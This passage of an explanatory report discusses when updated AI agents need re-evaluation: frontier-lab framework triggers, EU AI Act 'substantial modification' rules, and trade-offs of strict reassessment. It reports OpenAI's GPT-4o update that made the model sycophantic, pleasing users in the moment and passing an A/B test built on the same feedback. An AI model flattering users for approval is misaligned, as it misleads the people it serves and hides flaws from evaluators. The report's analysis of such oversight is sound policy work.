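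The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training, because its measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward was based on. If training teaches a model to please users in the moment, the model will tend to do well on a test of whether it pleases them. The expert testers judged the model's behaviour by OpenAI's own guidelines instead of by users' approval, which may be why some of them sensed a problem.

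OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception, unreliability or flaws in personality, even when the A/B test results look good. It said it was adding tests for sycophancy, would give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional "alpha" phase for users to try some models early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

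### What triggers a new evaluation

A fixed rule for when to test again is useful if developers can misjudge which updates are small. Early rules relied heavily on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 set a goal of evaluating models at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, set its threshold at a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation.

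Later versions of these frameworks depend more on judgements about capability. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every frontier model before external release, and incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers changes in how a model is deployed, such as major new features, if they make the earlier report inapplicable. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a risk assessment for the first external release of a new frontier model, and another for later versions of that model only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

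Anthropic has moved towards regular reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy matched capability levels with required safeguards, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic (2026) replaced this in February with version 3.0, a voluntary framework that called for a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps these reports and has sections on their timing and on external review. According to the August report, Anthropic had meanwhile updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. When a threshold changes, the same model can receive different verdicts in two reports, so readers have to compare the thresholds before the verdicts.

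The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to update their report on a model if they have reason to think its safety justification no longer holds, for example because of new tools, further training or a serious incident. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed.

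Each kind of trigger misses different changes:

| Trigger | Example of a change it misses |
|---|---|
| Compute | a new harness, tool or system prompt |
| Elapsed time | an update released the day after the last assessment |
| Measured capability | a change in behaviour with no gain in capability |

Compute is easy to measure and known in advance, but it is a poor guide to what a deployed agent can do. A different harness can raise a score sharply without any retraining, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

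A time limit catches gradual change that no single update would reveal, but it doesn't track what happens within the interval. At Cursor's pace, hundreds of checkpoints could pass between two half-yearly reports.

Measured capability is the trigger closest to what matters, but it works only if someone takes the measurement. A quick test run on every version can decide when a full assessment is due, though only for the abilities it covers. The GPT-4o update might well not have triggered a full assessment under such a rule, because flattery is not a capability in the usual sense. According to Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تقر في وثيقة الاكتتاب بقربها من الذكاء الاصطناعي المحسِّن لنفسه*, Anthropic acknowledges in an amended filing for its share offering that it has recognised a major acceleration in its development only after it had happened, and that this may happen again.

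The shop needs a combination too. It could repeat its tests after any announced change, after an alarm from a quick change-detection test, after an incident, and every few months regardless.

### "Substantial modification" in EU law

The EU's AI Act legally requires some agents to be reassessed after they change. Under Article 43, a high-risk system that has been substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes over the provider's duties.

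The definition does not mention capability, so an update that lets an agent solve twice as many tasks may fall outside it. An update that only stops the agent from logging events could fall within it, because logging is one of the requirements.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents by what they do. A customer service agent that processes refunds must follow rules on transparency and data protection, but it becomes high-risk only if it takes part in decisions such as those on credit or insurance. The duty to reassess would therefore not normally apply to the shop's agent. For agents to which it does apply, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

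The difficult case is an agent that changes through use. Suppose an agent that assesses credit applications keeps notes on past cases, and its decisions gradually change. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for adaptation after release. For high-risk systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. A provider could argue that its documentation of how the agent learns covers whatever the agent later learns.

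The opposing argument is that a learning procedure is different from its results, since the provider can describe how the agent writes notes without knowing what they will contain. If the notes lead the agent to judge some applicants inaccurately, its compliance has changed in a way that the initial assessment did not examine. The provider cannot answer this by pointing out that the agent's function is unchanged under Abel and colleagues' definition, because the initial tests covered only short histories.

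Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They also report that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance on agents or on changes in behaviour during use. Gardhouse and colleagues see a deeper problem in the Act's unstated assumption that developers can draw a boundary around a system at release and that its risks then stay fairly stable.

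A provider can reduce the uncertainty by setting limits in advance, such as which files the agent may write to and how much its error rates may change. Changes within those limits could reasonably count as foreseen, and a change beyond them would be a reason to reassess.

### Strict reassessment and faster fixes

The case for repeating the full assessment after every update is that nobody can reliably tell which updates are harmless. OpenAI expected a subtle change and had tested the update's parts separately. A full assessment also protects people who never agreed to try an experimental version, and a rollback can't undo some harms, such as a leak of customers' payment details.

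Delaying an update can also cause harm. Suppose the shop's old version mishandles 2% of conversations and the new one fixes the fault. During the 30 days of limited activation, 1,900 customers a day still get the old version, so about 1,140 conversations go wrong that an immediate release would have handled correctly. If the fault is a security hole, attackers can exploit it throughout that time. A strict rule might also lead developers to combine many changes into one large update, which makes it harder to find the cause when something goes wrong.

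A strict rule, applied literally, would have slowed even OpenAI's response to the sycophantic update. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, which produced another agent function that it had only hours to test. Few people would have wanted it to spend weeks on evaluation first.

A rule can allow for this by treating a return to a previously assessed version differently from a move to a new one. If the tools, memory and environment are unchanged, the old assessment applies again and the rollback can go ahead at once. An emergency fix that creates a new version can also go out quickly if the full tests follow within days. For other updates, the shop can base the length of testing on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrongly worded reply is easy to correct, so a new version that only drafts messages for staff can start after a short test. A version that can pay refunds or read payment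 details should wait for a longer test.
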